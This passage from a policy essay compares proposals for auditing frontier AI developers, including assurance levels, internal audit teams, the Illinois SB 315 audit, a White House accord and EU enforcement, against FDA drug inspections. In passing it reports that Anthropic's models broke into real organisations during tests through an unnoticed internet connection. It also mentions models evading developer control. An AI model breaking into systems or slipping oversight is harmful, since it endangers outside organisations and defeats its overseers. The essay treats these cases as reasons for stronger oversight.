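At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. The audit might reveal that a model can write working attack code, but not that the company has done a secret training run. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own evaluations and confirms that customers are getting the model that was audited. These checks can catch sloppy work and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud or problems in areas the auditor didn't sample.

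An AAL-3 auditor should catch most concealment. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant to satisfy someone who assumes the company will cheat whenever it can. Governments might need it, for example, to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their summary describes AAL-3 and AAL-4, the top two levels, as not yet feasible, but their detailed discussion calls AAL-3 at least "very difficult" and only AAL-4 infeasible. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, and they knew of no outside assessment of any frontier company's safety culture.

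Neither recommended level is likely to have prevented Anthropic's models from breaking into real organisations during tests. An AAL-1 auditor would probably have accepted the statement that the test environments had no internet access, since Anthropic and its partner Irregular both believed it. An AAL-2 auditor who repeated some of the evaluations might have found the open connection, but only by choosing an affected exercise and running it in Irregular's environment.

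The recommended minimum level, AAL-1, also fits poorly with the argument for auditing whole companies. An AAL-1 audit mainly examines one AI system, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that it reveals relatively little about the company. A developer could therefore meet the minimum while most of the abstraction errors remained possible.

For a similar price, an auditor could spend those weeks tracing a few worrying test results through evaluation, release and the safety assurance unit, which in the six-system scheme can block a training run or release. This would cover more of the company and could find a fault like the one in the invented example, where the head of testing had no power to delay a launch. But the auditor would learn less about what the model can do and would rely more on the company's records. At companies whose models METR and others already test, the broader audit would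 probably add more than further model testing.

### Coverage, follow-up and verdicts

The FDA tells its inspectors which system they must always examine, when to look further, and what a failed system means for the firm. The main text of *Frontier AI Auditing* contains no fixed rule on any of these points, though some passages come close to one.

An individual audit may concentrate on particular areas, as long as audits across the industry together cover all three lenses. AAL-2 sets minimum requirements for time and evidence but doesn't list the parts of a company that the auditor must visit. Everything a company does is presumed to be in scope only at AAL-3, and companies can't yet get an audit at that level. For now, one company's auditor could study security closely while another's ignores it, and both companies could advertise an AAL-2 audit. A fixed minimum for coverage, like FDA's,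 would make the results easier to compare.

Under the proposal, auditors could widen an audit when they discover something new. This freedom is valuable because a company couldn't object that the new problem was outside the agreed scope. But an auditor who is short of time might not use it. FDA, by contrast, treats a deficiency in one system as grounds for examining others.

The proposal also includes a rule for refusals, which the six-system scheme lacks. If a company denies access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a developer with terrible security could get a better result by refusing access than by granting it. The six-system scheme should adopt this rule so that a system the company refuses to open never counts as sound.

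The proposal differs most from FDA inspections in how auditors reach a verdict. Under FDA's rule, a firm is out of control if any one of its systems is. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors use their own judgement to weigh the findings, then state an overall conclusion with their reasons and any reservations. Two auditors could find the same weak security, and one might call the company's overall risk low because its models are not very capable, while the other might call it high. This flexibility avoids condemning a company for a minor fault, but it gives companies a reason to look for a more lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues recognise part of the problem and call for research on a standard way to combine findings, perhaps as a structured argument that the whole organisation is safe.

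The AI proposal has better rules than FDA's system for when a verdict should expire. Each certification would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and would be downgraded or flagged for review if any of them changed materially. A drug factory's classification generally lasts until FDA's next visit, which would be far too long for an AI product that can change overnight.

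A single assurance level for a whole report could still mislead. Showing that a company has a serious fault takes much less evidence than showing that it has none. An auditor might prove in three weeks that executives never read the evaluation results, and readers might discount the finding because the audit was only AAL-1. Giving each of the six systems its own result and level would be clearer. A report could then show, for example, that security failed on strong evidence and training passed on weak evidence.

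Independence is also a problem, because an AI company may well choose its auditor, while a drug firm can't choose its FDA inspector. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit and that payment never depend on the findings. They would also prefer that companies stopped paying their auditors directly, and hoped for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

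### Research on how the parts of AI systems fit together

If parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together, auditors need methods for examining the connections. Davis, Martin and Moon reviewed the research on such methods in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026). They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about audits centred on a system's integration. In 65.5% of these, researchers proposed or conceptualised an approach instead of applying an existing one.

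The review sorts the connections into three types, which a hospital can illustrate:

- Parts of one AI system can fail to fit together, for example if patient records reach a diagnostic model in the wrong format.
- An AI system can fit badly with the people around it, for example if doctors misuse its suggestions when deciding whom to treat first.
- Two AI systems can interact badly, for example if one summarises a patient's records and another uses the summary to estimate risk.

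Even in these 58 documents, researchers often paid little attention to the connections. They assessed technical performance in 69% of the documents, but they assessed whether the connected parts were compatible in only 10.3%, and whether it was clear who had the authority to make decisions in only 6.9%. Davis and colleagues criticise one study that claimed to audit AI systems for identifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only how well the models performed, which is an abstraction error by the auditors themselves.

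The review mainly covers AI products and their surroundings, because it included a document only if the audit's target was an AI system. About a third of the 58 documents concerned healthcare, and managers had a significant role in only 10.3% of the audits. A few studies came closer to auditing a company. One examined AI development at the drug maker AstraZeneca, where outside partners had supplied data and models. Depending on these partners limited what AstraZeneca and its auditors could examine, much as depending on Irregular left a gap in Anthropic's security work.

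Davis and colleagues searched the databases in November 2024, more than a year before the proposal by Brundage and his co-authors. They searched for "audit" near terms such as "AI", so they could have missed relevant work that used other words, and they acknowledge that industry work may be under-represented. Still, the review gives little reason to think that a tested method for auditing whole AI companies already existed. Most ideas in this field, like the six-system scheme, are proposals.

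### Could internal audit block a release?

Outside auditors may visit a company only occasionally, so it also needs people inside who check its work. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) describes a team that evaluates how well the company manages risk. The team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Whistleblowers could also take their concerns to it.

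The team Gomez and colleagues describe would examine models, the systems around them and governance. Annual audits would suit the parts of the company that change slowly, while a focused review after an incident could take six to eight weeks. A permanent head of internal audit could bring in outside specialists for technical work, and the most sensitive material could stay with the company's own staff.

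The case for making this team the safety assurance unit as well is that it would already be independent of the people who build the models and have direct access to the board. Combining the two would also require fewer experts, who are scarce.

The objection is that the team would be auditing its own decisions. Schuett uses the common Three Lines Model, in which the first line makes the product and is ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line supports and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line, which gives the board an independent view and takes no direct part in core operations. Approving a release is a core operation. If internal auditors approved ten releases this year, they could not credibly tell the board next year whether the company's approvals had been sound. Gomez and colleagues see a similar conflict when auditors check controls they recently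 helped design, and suggest a cooling-off period.

FDA expects a drug firm's quality unit to combine some of these roles by approving batches and assessing whether the other systems comply with the rules. This is less of a concern because FDA inspectors examine the quality unit on every routine visit. AI developers have no equivalent inspector, so someone else has to check the safety assurance unit.

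Keeping the two teams separate is therefore better. The safety assurance unit would have the power to block a release. Internal audit would examine how the unit uses that power and tell the board if executives override the unit or it never blocks anything. In the invented example, internal auditors could have traced earlier test results and warned the board that the head of testing couldn't delay a launch.

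One drawback is that internal auditors who discover a danger two days before a launch would have to persuade the safety assurance unit or the board to act. A company could let them impose a short pause until the board meets, but each pause would involve them more deeply in decisions they may later have to audit.

Separation doesn't guarantee independence either. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture the internal audit team, that internal audit slows work down, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise ineffective practices. Brundage and colleagues argue that internal audit alone is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. An outside auditor could still use internal audit's work by picking a few of its past warnings and checking what the board did about them.

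A small developer may struggle to staff both teams. It could hire an outside firm as its internal auditor and build its own team later. According to Gomez and colleagues, Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

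## What laws and company pledges ask AI auditors to examine

Under a new Illinois law, auditors will mainly check whether an AI developer has followed its own safety framework. Six companies have also promised the White House that outside auditors will assess whether their safety controls work. That assessment is broader, but the pledge is voluntary and gives nobody outside the companies the power to act if the auditors find problems. Neither the law nor the pledge gives auditors powers close to those of an FDA inspector.

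### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The state senate had passed it 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the act (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*).

The audit requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

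From the same date, these companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes their approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous, protection of unreleased weights, incident response, and risks from models they use internally. Within the six-system scheme, the list covers much of evaluation, security and release, and some of the safety assurance unit's work. It has no item on training data or how staff carry out training.

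Lawyers disagree about the scope of the audit. The law calls for an audit of compliance with "this Section", which covers the framework, the reports companies publish with new models, and false statements about risk. The duties to report serious incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. DLA Piper reads the audit as limited to the framework section, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describe an audit of compliance with the whole act.

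The narrow reading fits the wording better. Under it, an auditor could examine how a company responds to incidents without checking whether it told the state about them. But a later clause about which federal rules could substitute for the Illinois ones also refers to audits of incident reporting, so the drafters may have intended something wider.

### Following a framework and having a good one

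Much of the Illinois audit could be a checklist audit. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. An auditor can check whether the framework covers all ten subjects, whether the company reviewed it within the past year, and whether a report accompanied each new model.

The auditor's report must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff and given them the power to carry out the framework. Latham & Watkins expects auditors to consider whether these people have the authority and resources they need. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its test results when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. An auditor who took both requirements seriously would trace a worrying test result to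 the decision it was supposed to affect, and could find that the head of testing had no power to delay a launch.

The assessment of controls also covers how contractors carry out the framework, so an auditor would have grounds to ask about a partner like Irregular, whose test environments were connected to the internet without Anthropic's knowledge.

But the law lets each company decide how strict its framework is. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and another promises to withhold only models that could guide a novice through every step. Both then release models that give substantial help but can't guide a novice through the whole project. The first company has broken its framework and can be fined, while the second has followed its own and can expect a clean audit, even though its model is just as dangerous.

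The first company could avoid the problem next time by weakening its framework. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, which might be embarrassing, but the auditor would then judge the company against the weaker promise. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to independent verification. This is an advance because a company's published promises mean more if someone checks them, but it also makes ambitious promises riskier for companies.

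The law covers only "catastrophic risk", the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI's flattering update would therefore probably fall outside the audit. The Anthropic incidents involved the kind of behaviour the law covers but far too little harm, so Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to report them to the state. An Illinois auditor could still have examined how the company guards against a larger attack of the same kind. Under the Illinois law, giving a model to an outside tester doesn't count as a release if the main purpose is evaluation, a question the six-system scheme left open.

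### Access, payment and penalties in Illinois

The company must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the law. It may ban note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These restrictions are understandable when a document explains how to steal a model's weights, but they make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

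The law mentions materials but not interviews, and it does not explicitly give auditors the right to run their own tests on a model. Auditors could argue that they need both, because the law requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and auditors in other fields routinely interview staff. They would be wise to settle both points in the contract.

The contract should also cover what happens when the auditor finds something unexpected, because the law has nothing like FDA's follow-up rule. For example, an auditor who discovers that engineers have been sharing passwords could request more material on anything in the framework section, but the law doesn't require a wider search or make the company pay for the extra weeks of work.

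Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and can hire a different one the following year if it dislikes a strict report. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts on the safety of frontier models.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. Both offices can request access to the report, but the same redactions can apply. So if an auditor finds a serious security weakness, the state officials who could act on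 it might never read the details.

The conduct an audit reveals may violate the law, but a bad audit is not itself a violation. If a company has failed to follow its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers and a trivial sum for the largest developers. No clause allows the state to halt a model because of an audit or requires the company to respond to the auditor's recommendations.

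Publicity may therefore be the stronger sanction. Customers, investors and journalists will be able to read that a named auditor found material deviations, unless the company has redacted the important parts.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

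1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The companies should also make sure that models don't break into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

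This resembles the Three Lines Model that Schuett recommends, with an outside auditor added. It also has some advantages over the Illinois law. The auditor has to assess whether controls work, not only whether the company followed its procedures, and the accord addresses the kind of failure that occurred in Anthropic's tests. The controls apply during training, whereas the Illinois framework has no item on how training is done. The fourth layer requires someone to deal with the auditor's findings.

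The accord is weak because it creates no enforceable legal requirements. Mascellino reports that Trump told reporters it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord also does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. One might hire a team for a year and open its records, while the other pays for a two-week review of a single filter.

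The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to some, which Stan lists:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of their own staff to watch over the safety of models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Say publicly how and when they will introduce technical safety controls |
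| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The last item is only a target. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by then. No date has been set for finishing an audit, so a company could hire an auditor in December and have no report a year later.

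The order of the deadlines could also cause problems. An audit needs criteria, but a company may hire its auditor a month before it has even minimum standards for its controls. The auditor might then help write the standards and later judge the company against them. Desai warns about a similar conflict when an assessor has helped design the controls under review. The committee could also meet in January before the auditor has found anything, and the directors would then rely mainly on the company's own staff.

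The auditor could sensibly use the first month to agree on the scope. It could list every place where an unreleased model runs, including at outside partners, and ask the board committee to approve any exclusions in writing. This would take little effort, and if a problem later turned up outside the audit's scope, the records would show whether that area had been left out deliberately or by mistake.

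### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it does not require an audit. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, which Latham & Watkins distinguishes from a duty to hire an auditor. New York's law takes the same approach. Advocates pushed for third-party oversight in both states, but neither final law included it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

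Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed who should be allowed to audit AI developers, a question Illinois has left largely to the market. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enroll with the state.

The European Union relies more on its own regulator. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks the makers of the most capable models to have qualified outsiders evaluate those models, with some exceptions. It also asks companies to assess regularly whether they have followed their frameworks and whether the frameworks are adequate. The Illinois audit does not cover adequacy, though in Europe the company makes that judgement itself.

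Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it also binds companies that don't sign. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

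For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum European fine would be $300 million, a hundred times the most that Illinois can impose for a single violation. But Illinois requires an audit every year, even if nobody suspects a problem. The Commission investigates when it has a reason to, so it could miss a company whose problems have not yet attracted attention.

### Compared with an FDA inspection

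An AI auditor gets access because the company has signed a contract, whereas FDA inspectors have a legal right to enter a drug factory at reasonable times. If the factory's owner refuses to let them in, US law treats its drugs as adulterated, which makes them illegal to sell.

| Arrangement | What the auditor examines | Can findings widen the audit? | Who chooses the auditor? | What can follow a bad result? |
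|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the framework section, and internal controls | The law has no rule on this | The company | Publication with redactions, and fines of up to $3 million per violation |
| White House accord | Whether safety controls work | No public rule | The company | The board committee sees that staff fix the problem |
| EU rules | Models, and compliance with the AI Act | The Commission can demand more information | The company for evaluations under the code, the Commission for its own | Large fines, and restriction or withdrawal of a model |
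| FDA drug inspection | At least two of the firm's systems, always including quality | Yes, a deficiency is a reason to examine other systems | FDA sends its own staff | A warning letter, withheld approvals, an import ban or a court case |

Illinois law has no counterpart to FDA's rule that one failed system puts the whole firm out of control. The auditor decides whether the company has "substantially complied", and two auditors could disagree about whether a company with one bad security failure meets that standard. Publishing a result for each system would help here too, and the law does not prevent auditors from doing this.

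The Illinois law and FDA's rule also treat refusals differently. If an Illinois company withholds a document, the auditor can complain, resign or mention it in the report. The attorney general could perhaps argue that the company has failed to get the audit the law requires, but a court would have to decide what was "reasonably necessary". Under FDA's rule, a firm faces consequences as soon as it refuses.

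### The case for private auditors

Governments have good reasons to leave this work to private firms. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and AI companies can pay them far more than a state agency can. The FDA has trouble keeping experienced inspectors even in an industry it has regulated for decades. A private firm can hire specialists for a single audit and pay them market rates.

Private auditors can also move faster. FDA took nearly eight months to send Intas a warning letter. An AI company might have replaced the model under review by then. Desai describes a recent service from the professional body for American accountants and AIUC, an AI certification organisation, that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. It covers only AI agents, not the whole developer, but it shows how quickly private firms can produce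 a new service.

Private oversight also has precedents. Malackowski and Malackowski compare the Illinois law to the founding of Underwriters Laboratories, which grew out of a laboratory that an insurance investigator opened in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products. They argue that a profession tends to form once someone finds a reliable way to measure a new technology's risks. The comparison is encouraging, but a laboratory can test whether a lamp will catch fire more dependably than anyone can test whether a model will misbehave.

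It is also unclear which existing firms should do the work. Large accounting firms know how to audit an organisation against written requirements but have to learn about frontier models. Specialist AI evaluators know the models but mostly test them rather than audit companies. Malackowski and Malackowski add that many evaluators have research relationships with the developers, and say the law forbids this. That seems too strong, because the law bars financial interests and would probably allow an unpaid research collaboration, though a reader of the audit report would want to know about it.

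### The case against letting the client choose

An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to be lenient, whereas an FDA inspector's salary does not depend on whether a factory's owner likes the report. The problem is worse in the AI industry because there are so few clients. If a specialist firm audits all six signatories for equal fees, losing one would cut its income by a sixth, and a firm with only two such clients would lose half.

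A large accounting firm could afford to lose one AI client, but it may also hope to sell that client tax advice or consulting worth more than the audit, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron. The Illinois ban on financial interests might cover such contracts, but the law doesn't define the term.

Concern for reputation can keep auditors strict only if a failure becomes public and people can connect it to the audit. Only then could a firm that approved a dangerous company lose its other clients, which is the usual argument for relying on reputation. Under the accord, the companies have not promised to publish their auditors' reports. Even in Illinois, redactions could hide what the auditor knew. Clients who want a lenient audit might also see a reputation for leniency as an advantage.

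Most of the people calling for stricter rules on auditors have a commercial interest in them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance. The Malackowskis co-founded a company in the same business. In Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Qualification requirements would also protect established firms from new competitors.

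Their interest does not make them wrong. Anyone can read the Illinois law and confirm that it creates no licence, register or disciplinary board for auditors. Their interest matters more when they propose solutions. Accreditation is the solution that suits an accredited firm best, and it would not by itself stop a company from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one that is also accredited.

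Taking the choice of auditor away from the company would directly address the auditor's dependence on it. Illinois already charges large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. Legislators could add the cost of audits to these fees and have the state assign an auditor to each company for, say, three years. The auditors could still work for private firms on private salaries. FDA's experience with medical devices offers some support for this approach. It accepts audits by private organisations in place of its own routine inspections, but only if regulators have recognised those organisations.

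The drawback is that an emergency management agency would have to judge who is competent to audit a frontier developer, and it might choose badly at first. Because so few firms are qualified, the assigned auditor could also have worked recently for a competitor, and the developer would have good reason to worry about its secrets.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

An audit helps only if someone acts on it, and the public record on this is not reassuring. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and independent evaluators from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 of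 these met their criteria for significant risk.

The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found none for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies did nothing. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that fixed a weakness quietly, perhaps to avoid alerting criminals to it, would be counted the same as one that ignored it. But even if companies quietly fixed half of the 154, the other 77 would make up 43% of all significant findings.

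An evaluator who publishes a paper also has less standing than an auditor. Nobody had to answer these reports, whereas the accord's board committees are supposed to make sure staff fix the problems auditors find. Audits could therefore have a much higher response rate, but it could be just as hard to measure, because the public may never see the findings or the repairs.

The Belfer Center compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, drugs and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes could help. Drug firms generally have 15 business days to answer an inspector's observations, and the FDA usually visits again before it accepts that a serious problem is fixed. The Illinois law gives the company 30 days to publish the auditor's report but sets no deadline for fixing the problems it describes. A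 company and its auditor could close much of this gap without new legislation by agreeing in their contract that the company will answer each finding in writing and the auditor will return to test the fixes.
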